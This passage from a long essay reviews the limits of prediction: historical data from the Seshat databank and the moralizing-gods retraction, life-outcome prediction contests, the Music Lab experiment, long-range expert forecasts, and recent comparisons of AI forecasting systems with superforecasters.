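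Part of this arrow comes from the method. The drift is an average of the observed steps, so those steps will tend to agree with it. Even a random walk can appear to have a direction if it is scored on the data used to fit the equation. An out-of-sample test would remove this problem, but the study does not include one. The researchers set aside a tenth of the steps at a time while training their networks, but they used these steps to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. They then pooled all the networks and compared the simulated paths with the same histories they had used for training. The simulations reproduce the average course and spread of those histories quite well, which shows that the equation is a fair summary of them.

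A real test would not be difficult to design. Researchers could fit the equation to the years up to 2012 and check whether its probabilities for the next decade were more accurate than a forecast of no change. Or they could fit it without any of the regions that Rome ruled and check how well it predicts them.

Such a test would also show whether the rules stay fixed, as the equation assumes for both regions and countries. Bae and colleagues let the rules change over time in a third dataset, the frequency of 364 English words in books since 1850, which has dense enough observations to allow this. Words associated with reasoning became more common until about 1980, while words associated with emotion became less common. Both trends then reversed, and the fitted drift changed with them. A forecaster who had measured the drift in 1970 and assumed it would last would have got the direction wrong.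 Popper accused historicists of this error when they mistook trends for laws.

### How missing gods reversed a result

Some scholars hold that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing helped large societies form by making strangers trust one another. In a 2019 study in *Nature*, Harvey Whitehouse, Turchin and their co-authors used Seshat data from twelve regions to examine whether belief in these "moralizing gods" first appeared before or after societies became complex. They reported that complexity came first, and that the belief appeared only in societies of around a million people.

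Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, examined the computer code. Of the 801 observations about moralizing gods, 490 were unknown, and the code had changed all 490 to "absent", which the original paper did not mention. Seshat contained a known absence before the first known presence in only one region, and other historians dispute that case.

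The gaps were more common for small societies, because evidence of a belief usually requires writing and small societies seldom had it. Hawaii's gods enter the data when Europeans arrive and describe them, although Hawaiians had probably believed in punishing spirits long before. Recording missing evidence as absence of belief therefore makes gods appear in the data only once a society is large and literate, which is the same order of events that the study reported as a finding.

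Beheim and colleagues reversed the result by moving each first appearance of the gods back by one century, the shortest interval in the data. Complexity then grew almost twice as fast after the gods appeared as before. When they dropped the unknown cases, they estimated statistically that belief emerged on average about 960 years before its first record.

The original team retracted the paper in July 2021, more than two years after critics first posted their objection. In the retraction notice, reproduced by Retraction Watch (2021), they accept that they should have labelled many cases "absent" or "inferred absent" in the databank itself instead of converting blanks during the analysis, but maintain that their conclusions still hold. In *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the question with more data and a different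 statistical method, and again found that the largest increases in complexity came before belief in moralizing gods.

They may be right. The new labels at least make the assumption visible, and a specialist who infers that a belief was absent may have good reasons. But where a society left no texts, the answer now rests on that specialist's judgement, and more statistics cannot check it. Beheim told Retraction Watch that he had objected less to the conclusion than to the lack of openness about how much was missing. (Six of his co-authors work on a rival historical database, an interest they declared.)

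Missing data may affect the drift too. Bae and colleagues kept only records with complete values, which left 358 observations for 25 regions over more than five thousand years. Most of those observations describe large, well-organised polities. Societies that collapse often stop leaving records, so the data may omit some declines and make history look more like a steady climb than it was.

### What AI can add

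In 2024 a group that included Turchin used Seshat to build HiST-LLM, a test for language models. It drew on about 36,000 entries covering 600 societies. For each question a model had to identify whether a trait was present or absent, and whether specialists knew this directly or had inferred it. Random guessing would score 25%. The best of the seven models, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46%, and the weakest scored about 34%. The better models did worst on sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania.

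Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current AI systems can answer questions about history. A high score from a newer model would also be hard to interpret, because much of Seshat is public and the answers may have been in the model's training data. If they were, the model's agreement with Seshat would not independently confirm that the databank is correct.

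AI could be most useful to Seshat for reading sources. There are far more excavation reports, inscriptions and untranslated chronicles than any team of coders can read, and some of them must contain answers to Seshat's unknowns. Researchers already use machines for simpler versions of this work. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos read no Russian, so they translated six Russian works with DeepL and coded only the details they thought it would translate reliably, such as the period and region each work covered.

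The moralizing-gods dispute shows how using AI to fill gaps in the databank could go wrong. Nobody wrote down what Hawaiians believed in 1200. An AI system asked to fill that gap will infer an answer from what similar societies believed, and its guess may be sensible. But if researchers then use the completed table to test whether similar societies have similar beliefs, they will partly be testing the assumption the system used to complete it. HiST-LLM did not offer "unknown" as an answer, so it could not measure how well a model identifies missing evidence, which matters as much for this kind of work as factual accuracy.

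AI has contributed less to the analysis than one might expect. Bae and colleagues replaced their neural networks for the Seshat regions with a far simpler method, which assumes that drift changes in a straight line across the map and that scatter is the same everywhere. The two methods ranked the historical steps in much the same order (rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.84), because there are too few observations for a more powerful method to find much fine detail.

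### One run of world history

Whether more data would help depends on how often the development being studied has happened independently. Farming is the best case. Shin and colleagues note that people domesticated plants and animals separately in about a dozen regions, and that population growth and then cities followed in many parts of both the Old World and the New. The Americas had almost no contact with Europe, Asia and Africa for more than ten thousand years, yet they also produced states, monuments and taxation. This is the closest thing we have to a repeat of history, and it is better evidence for a broad tendency than any equation fitted to the pooled data.

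Industrialisation began once, in Britain, and other countries copied it. Many more variables about eighteenth-century Lancashire might explain how it happened there, but we could not use them to estimate how often a world like ours industrialises.

Adding regions helps less than it seems to, because regions influence one another. If the histories of any two have a correlation of 0.2, the present 25 regions provide as much information as about 4.3 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that number above five. The 148 modern countries are linked even more closely. The equation assumes that random shocks hit each country separately, but unusual changes cluster in the financial crisis of 2009 and the pandemic of 2020.

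More data could still help a good deal. Better-dated records would separate drift from scatter more cleanly, and studies of regions that Seshat covers thinly would show whether the tendency holds outside the large literate empires. Neither would help much in forecasting the future of the most advanced societies. The drift at any position is an average over societies that have been there, and Seshat's data stop in 1800. A forecast for 2100 needs the drift at levels of wealth and technology that no society has yet reached. No one can rerun the world from 1800 to see how much of what followed was chance, though sociologists have done something similar on a small scale by starting separate groups of people from the same point in the laboratory.

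## Life outcomes and hit songs: what stays unpredictable with good data

Gaps in the record limit what we can learn about ancient states. Researchers who study living people have far better data, since they can interview the same families for years, and a few governments keep registers of every resident's income, schooling and household. If missing data were the main obstacle to forecasting, predictions from this data should be accurate. Sociologists have tested this on individual lives. They have also rerun history on a small scale in an online music market, which showed how much still depends on chance.

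### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families study follows thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. Interviewers questioned their parents, their teachers and eventually the children, visited their homes, and tested their vocabulary and reading. In 2017 the study held data on the children at age fifteen that outside researchers had not yet seen. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest that used these data. Entrants received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades, the child's grit, the household's material hardship, eviction, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken job training. They could train their models on the outcomes of half the families,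 and the organisers scored 160 teams on families whose outcomes they had withheld.

The score was

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors from always predicting the average).

An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. Salganik and colleagues report that the best R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and only 0.03 to 0.06 for the other four outcomes. Because R² is based on squared errors, a score of 0.19 means the typical error in predicting a child's grades was only 10% smaller than when predicting the average for everyone.

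A regression with four variables predicted outcomes nearly as well as the winning entries and better than many of the 160 entries. The variables were the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, plus the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was nine. Nearly thirteen thousand further variables and extensive machine learning therefore improved the predictions very little.

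A low R² is compatible with real knowledge about groups, so these scores don't necessarily conflict with the more than 750 journal articles that researchers had already written from the same data. Suppose 9% of families in one group and 3% in another of equal size will face eviction. The first group's risk is three times as high, which a housing charity would want to know. But a forecaster who made the best possible use of these rates would score an R² of only 0.016, because most families in both groups keep their homes.

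The teams used varied methods but made much the same mistakes. Even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the actual outcomes, and the size of an error depended mainly on the family and hardly at all on the method. Much of this pattern can be explained by arithmetic, without assuming that some families lead unusually chaotic lives. A model with little useful information predicts something near the average for everyone. If it gives every family a 6% chance of eviction, its squared error is 0.004 for a family that stays and 0.88 for one that is evicted, whatever the method. The largest errors were indeed for cases far from the average, such as children with very high or very low grades. The agreement between teams makes it unlikely that better modelling of these data would have helped much. It doesn't show whether other data would have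 helped, because all the teams had the same variables.

### Irreducible error and learning error

To learn what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many whose children had done much better or worse at school than the best model predicted. They divide the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

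expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error is the variance in outcomes among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the squared gap between the model's prediction and the true average for those people. Suppose that among children who look identical in the data, half have a grade average of 2 and half have 4. The best possible prediction for each child is 3, which has a squared error of 1. A model that predicts 3.5 has an expected squared error of 1.25, and the extra 0.25 is learning error.

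In the interviews, some irreducible error came from events after the last measurement. A girl the researchers call Bella lost her father when she was between nine and fifteen, her mother became depressed, and Bella's grades collapsed. Charles, who attended school online, spent the one term that counted working in the basement, where he played video games. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 and he got 1.75, but he recovered once his mother moved him back upstairs. Other causes existed earlier, but the survey missed them, such as the elderly neighbour who got Lola ready for school every morning. The survey also recorded some things too coarsely. At nine, Hennessey described herself as "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option, which did not distinguish ordinary coolness from the violent conflict in her home.

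Collecting more variables reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error, because the model has more to estimate. Even if an expert could cut the list to 1,000 variables and allow only pairs of them to interact, the model would have 500,500 quantities to estimate from 2,121 children with known grades. Data on more children would reduce learning error, but not the error caused by events after the survey, such as a father's death.

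The interviews cannot show how much of the error comes from each part. They also took place after the outcomes were known, when almost any family can find a reason for a bad school year. Many children keep up their grades after their fathers die, and 40 interviews cannot establish how often that happens.

The word "irreducible" is also too strong for this definition, since the error shrinks when someone measures something new. Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that researchers can therefore never know how close they are to the true limit of prediction, and should speak only of what is predictable with current data and technology. They are right that no failed prediction proves an outcome unpredictable, but by the same reasoning, no number of failures could count against the hope that better data will succeed. Estimating the role of chance directly is more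 informative, and researchers have now done this for births.

### Whole-population registers and language models

In the Dutch PreFer challenge of 2024, 147 researchers tried to predict who among residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in 2021–2023, using data from 2020 and earlier. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024), which set out the design, contrasts a "wide" survey that covers many subjects, including people's plans, with "long" registers that follow the entire population. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Births are difficult to predict*. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted births that happened) with recall (the share of actual births that were predicted) and equals 1 for a perfect model.

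| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes for training | 987 | about 4 million |
| F1 from a few demographic variables | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| F1 from stated intentions alone | 0.64 | not available |
| Best F1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

The registers covered four thousand times as many people as the survey, but the models trained on them predicted no better. Part of the survey's lead came from births being more common in its sample, and when Sivak and colleagues corrected for this, its score fell to 0.63. But when they compared the best model from each dataset on the same people, the survey model still made smaller errors, mainly because the survey had asked people whether and when they intended to have children. A regression on that answer alone beat most of the models submitted for the survey data.

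Newer AI did not help here either. Life2vec is a Danish model that represents a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model represents a sentence as a sequence of words. A version adapted to the Dutch registers scored 0.57, as did a large language model trained on life histories written out as text. Both scored slightly lower than an established method based on decision trees. The best register model improved little when trained on more than about 100,000 people, and all five leading models missed the same 21% of people who had a child. These results suggest that the records lacked the necessary information. Still, the contest closed in October 2024, and today's much stronger models might extract more from the same records.

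To estimate the ceiling on predicting births, Sivak and colleagues simulated people who know whether they want a child and never change their minds. The only remaining uncertainties were how soon couples conceive, whether a pregnancy ends in a birth, and whether contraception fails. A model given everyone's age, partnership and intention still fell short of a perfect score, and the ceiling depends mostly on how many births one attributes to failed contraception. Real people also separate, lose jobs and change their minds, so the true ceiling is probably lower. Medical tests could raise it by predicting some of the fertility differences that the simulation treats as luck.

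A stronger result for language models comes from Germany. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the written-out histories of about 65,000 people to predict the next event in a person's life, such as a marriage, a new job or an illness. It predicted the right event 61.6% of the time, hardly better than the 58.2% of XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method. But it got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for XGBoost. This large improvement in timing shows that earlier methods had not reached the limit for this task, but the new model still got the event or the age wrong in nearly two cases out of three.

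### The same songs in parallel worlds

In all these contests, people's lives happened only once, so researchers had to infer the role of chance. Salganik, Dodds and Watts could observe it in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) because they ran the same process several times. Their website, Music Lab, let 14,341 visitors, mostly American teenagers, listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The site randomly assigned some visitors to an independent group that saw only the names of bands and songs, and the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

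The researchers measured a song's success by its share of all downloads. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 when one song gets every download. They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share between two worlds, so a song with 6% of downloads in one world and 2% in another differs by four percentage points. Some difference would arise just from who happened to visit, so they also split the independent group at random into halves, each as large as a world, and compared those.

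They ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in random order and then with the worlds listing them by popularity, which made other people's choices more conspicuous. Salganik and Watts (2009) report in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that the Gini coefficient in the first experiment was 0.24 among independent listeners and between 0.28 and 0.42 in the eight worlds. In the second, it was 0.19 among independent listeners and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the worlds. In both experiments, success was less predictable in the worlds than among independent listeners. Unpredictability was about 50% higher in the second experiment than in the first, though this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

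The same process raised both inequality and unpredictability. In the second experiment, visitors to the worlds had almost a 50% chance of listening to the song in first place, but only about a 5% chance of listening to one in the middle of the list. A song that was lucky with its first few visitors therefore gained more listeners, and so more downloads. This widened the gap between the leading songs and the rest, and it meant that which songs led depended on early luck, the same path dependence as in the urn.

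The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did well. But in the second experiment, knowing exactly how popular each song was among independent listeners would have reduced the error in predicting shares in one of the worlds by only 16%, compared with guessing that all songs would do equally well. In a third experiment, with an older crowd who listened to twice as many songs each, the reduction was 38%. Knowing which songs had succeeded in a world from one crowd barely helped to predict which would succeed in a world from the other.

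The sizes of these effects may not hold outside the experiment, which used an artificial market with 48 songs, no radio and no advertising, where at least half of the visitors listened to no more than one song. The direction of the effects is much more certain, because visitors were assigned to worlds at random and the worlds were otherwise identical.

### A limit for an ideal predictor

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, looked for a similar limit outside the laboratory. They tried to predict how many times Twitter users would share a link, using only what was known before someone posted it. Their data covered 852 million posts, including details of the content, the person posting and that person's past success. Their best model reached an R² of 0.48. A model using only the poster's past success did nearly as well, and the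 content was almost no help in prediction.

They then simulated posts spreading through an artificial network of seven million users and tested how well an ideal predictor, who knew exactly who posted each item and how contagious it was, could forecast the spread. When all posts were equally contagious, the predictor's R² was about 0.93. When contagiousness varied by 15% around its average, the R² fell to 0.60, even though the predictor knew how contagious each post was.

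Variation in how contagious posts are hurts even a predictor who knows about it, because more contagious posts have much less certain outcomes. In a simple model, each person who shares a post leads r others to share it on average, with the actual number following a Poisson distribution (the usual one for counts of independent chance events). If r is below 1, a chain that starts with one person has an average size of 1/(1 − r) and a variance of r/(1 − r)³. At r = 0.2 the average is 1.25 and the standard deviation about 0.6. At r = 0.8 the average is 5 and the standard deviation 10, so the average is a worse guide to any single case when people influence one another more.

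This ceiling also depends on what the predictor knows. Someone who knew which followers would be looking at their phones at a given moment might do better than 0.60. But Martin and colleagues also found that small errors in estimating contagiousness sharply reduced accuracy, so a real forecaster would probably do worse than the ideal one.

### When numbers cancel noise and when they do not

Societies can be predictable even when individual lives are not. Suppose each of a million people independently has a 15% chance of having a child within three years. The expected number of parents is 150,000, with a standard deviation of about 360, or a quarter of one per cent of the expected number. A government can therefore plan nurseries without knowing which households will have the babies.

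Two models show this cancellation. An earlier Twitter model, which Martin and colleagues review, explained only 34% of the variation between individual cascades, but its predictions matched average cascade sizes almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98. The German language model usually got the event or the age wrong for an individual, but the lives it generated closely matched the ages at which the population as a whole married, had children and died.

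The calculation for births assumes that everyone's chance stays at 15%. If a recession lowered it to 13%, the forecast would be wrong by 20,000 people, more than fifty times the standard deviation, and a larger population would not reduce the percentage error. The Fragile Families and PreFer contests could not test for this kind of error because contestants trained models on some people's outcomes and predicted other people's from the same period. Sivak and colleagues propose repeating the PreFer contest on later generations, which would show whether the patterns last.

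Social influence creates a different problem, because it can turn small accidents into differences that do not average out. If listeners chose independently, a song's share would settle towards the same value in every group as the groups grew. But in the Music Lab worlds, unpredictability levelled off after about 700 people had taken part, and Salganik, Dodds and Watts saw no sign that more participants would have changed it much.

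Interactions between people can weaken a disturbance as well as amplify it, as Xu and colleagues point out. For example, drivers who avoid a crowded road spread out more evenly than drivers who choose at random. Interactions amplify a disturbance only when people copy one another strongly enough to outweigh whatever pulls them back.

Even where copying is strong, some features of the result can be predictable. All eight worlds in the second Music Lab experiment ended with similar inequality, though different songs led them. A forecaster could have said with confidence that a few songs would take a large share of the downloads, but not which ones. The first forecast may be enough for the record industry as a whole, but when a society chooses a ruler, who wins may shape much of what follows.

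A government that steers by feedback control can wait to see who is winning before it acts. Martin and colleagues excluded what they call "peeking", or predicting a cascade's final size after watching it begin, because it does not show how to create a success. Peeking usually works much better than predicting beforehand because early leaders tend to stay ahead, but that also makes them hard to displace.

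## Scored forecasts: experts over 25 years, AI systems over months

The contests over school grades, births and shared links tested statistical models on events at most a few years away. A government that wants to know whether a neighbour will build a nuclear weapon usually asks specialists, who rarely give a probability that can be checked decades later. The psychologist Philip Tetlock persuaded a few dozen people to give such probabilities in 1988 and 1997, and the last of their 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* and report the first systematic evidence of long-range skill in this field. AI systems now match some of the best human forecasters, but on questions that come due within months.

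### Bombs and borders

The first round had 13 forecasters and the second had 34. Both groups estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible changes of territory through secession, war or negotiation. People counted as specialists if the subject was central to their careers. Fifteen qualified on nuclear weapons and nine on borders, and the others were well-educated generalists.

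Tetlock and colleagues wanted questions that were difficult but possible to forecast. This ruled out questions nobody could answer, such as who will be the American president in 25 years, and questions with obvious answers, such as whether Iceland will build a nuclear bomb. Among the cases they chose, change was uncommon but not extremely rare.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Changes within 25 years | 5 of 42 (12%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |
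| Specialists' Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Generalists' Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Score from always giving the average rate | about 0.077 | 0.128 |
| Growth in error per year of distance | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The Brier scores, where lower is better, are averages over the three time spans. The nuclear specialists score about 0.56 on the R² scale used in the Fragile Families Challenge, and the other three groups score between 0.24 and 0.28. The best prediction of a teenager's grades in the Challenge scored 0.19. This comparison favors the forecasters of world politics, because Pakistan and Sweden are easier to tell apart than two nine-year-olds. Still, the scores are evidence against the view that nobody in 1988 could say anything useful about 2013.

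A Brier score splits into parts that show where the specialists' advantage lay:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution.

Calibration error is small if events that a forecaster gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Uncertainty depends only on how often things changed, and equals the score from always giving the average rate. Resolution measures how well forecasts separate cases where something happens from cases where nothing does. All the groups were well calibrated, with errors of 0.002 or 0.003. The nuclear specialists had better resolution than the generalists, at 0.046 against 0.023. They also raised fewer false alarms. When they gave a candidate more than a 50% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power, it failed to become one 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists.

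The specialists were better at identifying which countries were at risk than at predicting when change would come. Only one of the 42 nuclear questions ended in a change within five years, so someone who answered zero every time would have scored 0.024, about the same as the specialists. Over 25 years the same method would have scored 0.12, and the specialists beat it by a wide margin, so the forecast horizon on these questions was at least 25 years. The models of fragile states were also more reliable in identifying the countries at risk than in predicting the date.

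All the nuclear changes came from three countries. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Because the study counts each country once per round and time span, the nuclear data contain ten "changes", and Pakistan accounts for five of them. The significance test treats 126 averages, one for each candidate and time span, as separate observations, which makes the specialists' lead look more certain than data from three countries can justify.

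On borders, specialists did no better than generalists, and as forecasts looked further ahead, error grew about 2.5 times as fast as it did for nuclear weapons programmes. A plausible reason is that specialists can follow the reactors, centrifuges and years of work that a weapons programme needs, but have much less to follow on borders, which often move because a war breaks out or a government falls.

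Error grows partly because more things change over a longer time, which moves the odds of change closer to even and makes outcomes harder to predict. On the nuclear questions, someone who knew the true rate would have scored 0.023 over five years and 0.105 over 25. A forecaster's score can therefore get worse over longer periods even as their lead over the baseline grows. On borders, the 25-year score was about 0.15, against 0.174 for someone who knew the true rate, so even there forecasters still showed some skill.

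Long-range probabilities also call for a calculation that people do badly. If an event has a chance f each year, independently of other years, its chance over T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T,

so a risk of 1% a year becomes 63% over a century. Most people who gave a five-year risk of 10% or more raised it too little for the later dates. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula.

The 1997 group also gave the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Over 25 years, specialists put it at 11% and generalists at 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but had a nuclear war broken out before 2007 they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. With one run of history, the result can't show which group had the better estimate. (For the century to 2097 the two groups nearly agree, at about 40%.)

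Tetlock and colleagues draw a lesson from this about scoring forecasts of rare disasters. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, and one who gave it 10% gets 0.81, a modest difference given that their probabilities differed tenfold. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is 4.6 for the first forecaster and 2.3 for the second. Under this rule, a forecaster who builds a good record by dismissing every catastrophe gets a much larger penalty when one happens.

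They acknowledge the study's weaknesses. It was a sideline to a larger project, with few forecasters, a crude measure of expertise and too little time to think. The answer scale moved in steps of 0.1, so a person who believed a risk was 3% had to enter zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. They had also chosen slow-moving variables to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and the period turned out to be fairly calm. They regard the result as proof that long-range skill can exist on some topics, and think it unwise to conclude more.

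### Why older forecasts teach so little

Luke Muehlhauser found it hard to learn much of value from the many long-range forecasts that engineers, think tanks and government panels published in the 1960s and 1970s, although these ought to offer a much bigger sample. He studied them in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* because the foundation makes grants based on its own long-range forecasts.

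Many of the old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Others are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources found for the true figure disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Hardly any of the old forecasts came with a probability. Without probabilities, nobody can tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time was well calibrated, having been 50% sure of each prediction, or overconfident, having been 90% sure.

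Forecasts also usually lack a baseline for comparison. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, close to the real figure of about 6.1 billion. Extending the growth of the previous twenty years in a straight line would have given about 5.9 billion, which is roughly as close and takes no expertise.

Muehlhauser adds that the forecasters had little reason to try hard, since in most cases nobody planned to check their answers. When one method seemed to do better than another, the studies were rarely designed to show why. Even a good record on one kind of question may not carry over to the questions a grantmaker or a ministry wants answered.

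Tetlock's earlier work avoids most of these faults, but its forecasts do not reach far ahead. In his Expert Political Judgment project, most of the forecasts scored by 2005 ran from one to five years. Accuracy fell towards chance over that range, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected from how people cite the project. The later Good Judgment Project popularized the word "superforecaster" for a person with a proven record among the most accurate in scored forecasting tournaments. Most of its questions concerned events one to six months away, so AI systems that match superforecasters are matching people who earned the title on short-range questions.

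### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary frontier model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that using one is like using any other AI, but slower and more expensive.

The company Cassi AI's system has a typical design. Given a question, such as whether a governing party will keep its majority, it first generates sub-questions (when the vote is, what the polls show, how often such parties lose) and search queries for each. It then retrieves current material and discards anything old or irrelevant. Several models each produce a forecast from the remaining material. Finally, another model reviews their reasoning and produces a single probability.

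Combining several forecasts helps for a mathematical reason. Suppose two models give 0.2 and 0.6 to an event that does not happen. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20. The average of the two forecasts is 0.4, with a squared error of only 0.16. In general,

error of the average forecast = average error of the forecasts − variance among them.

So the average forecast is never worse than the individual forecasts are on average, and averaging helps most when they disagree. This also holds for human forecasts. In the 25-year study, averaging helped most with the longest-range forecasts, perhaps because much of the disagreement about them was noise. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the forecasts share.

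*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) argues that the main advantage of AI forecasting systems is thoroughness. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. It can do in half an hour what would take de Neufville a week, so it can look up a base rate where a person would have to rely on judgement. The systems still sometimes misapply probability, miss connections and give too much weight to their own reasoning.

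### Level with the best people

ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, uses two sorts of question. Software generates some from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of political violence. The others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often concern one-off events that call for judgement. In July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best AI entry, Cassi's system, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On the market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI entry to rank above the superforecasters'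 median forecast.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a separate series, FutureEval, in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero would be a draw:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
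| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' 0.26-point lead last summer is no evidence that they were better, because two equally good teams would differ by at least that much in about 93% of such contests. It doesn't prove that the teams were equal either. For the spring season, Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a modest advantage for either side. Still, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer. Averaging more bots did not help, because the extra ones were worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

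On 20 August 2026, a bot called laertes led the summer Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to people and bots, with 661 points to 621 for the best human. Bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville compares such tournaments to exhibition matches, which can show that bots are serious competitors but not that they equal the best people. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, counts the Cup among the contests in which AI now equals or beats top human performance.

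### Objections to the parity claim

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result. The company sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are specific. The human forecasts in the comparison date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their answers little. They normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in, and they do better that way. Later comparisons rely on a statistical extrapolation, which the Forecasting Research Institute agrees becomes less reliable over time.

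FutureEval addresses part of this objection because its professionals and bots forecast in the same season. In July, Good Judgment could still cite the professionals' large lead in FutureEval as evidence in favor of human forecasters. After the spring and summer results, FutureEval no longer supports that case. The results do not show how bots would do against a team of superforecasters who discuss a question and update their forecasts for months.

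The Forecasting Research Institute scheduled a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. On 19 November, Alexander was still relying on the July comparison. Good Judgment expects the new round to become outdated too, and would prefer a continuous contest on questions that decision-makers have asked. It considers many of the current questions trivial, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup.

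Good Judgment's most important objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. When GPT-4.5 could see the market price for prediction-market questions, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with that price. The price already reflects the judgement of many human traders, so a system that repeats it will score well without adding anything. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test of an AI system on American interest-rate decisions. The system matched the market but did not beat it, and its written reasoning relied on market figures.

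Trading profits would be good evidence of independent forecasting skill, since a trader can't make money by agreeing with the market price. At a conference in June 2026, one founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. A trader who kept betting at fair odds would manage that about once in 57,000 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation for any single trader chosen beforehand. But this is the founder's own account, and founders whose bots lost all their money have less reason to talk, so it supports independent skill but doesn't establish it.

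Reliance on market prices is most limiting for long-run forecasts. A system that copies prices can still give a useful quick answer about next month. But there is rarely an active market on the state of a country in 2050, so the system would have to rely on whatever judgement it has of its own.

### Beyond a year

The scores for today's AI systems cover months. Metaculus reports that the 297 scored questions in the spring FutureEval all resolved between January and May 2026. A system can enter the main ForecastBench table 50 days after it submits forecasts. No system that first competed in 2026 has a forecast in these contests that is more than a year old.

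Human crowds have a somewhat longer record. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million resolved contracts on four platforms, with time spans from hours to years, and found that events the markets gave a p% chance happened about p% of the time. The markets were therefore well calibrated, as were the forecasters of 1988 and 1997. Calibration is useful but limited, because someone who answers every question with the base rate is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one country from another. The averages also conceal systematic bias that the study found in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

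It is unclear whether AI's skill at forecasting months ahead will carry over to decades. Some of it should, because looking up base rates, compounding risks correctly and averaging out noise are all more valuable at long range, and the 25-year study suggests that many people do these things badly. But much of AI's current advantage comes from finding relevant facts quickly, and most of the facts that will determine an event in 2050 do not exist yet.

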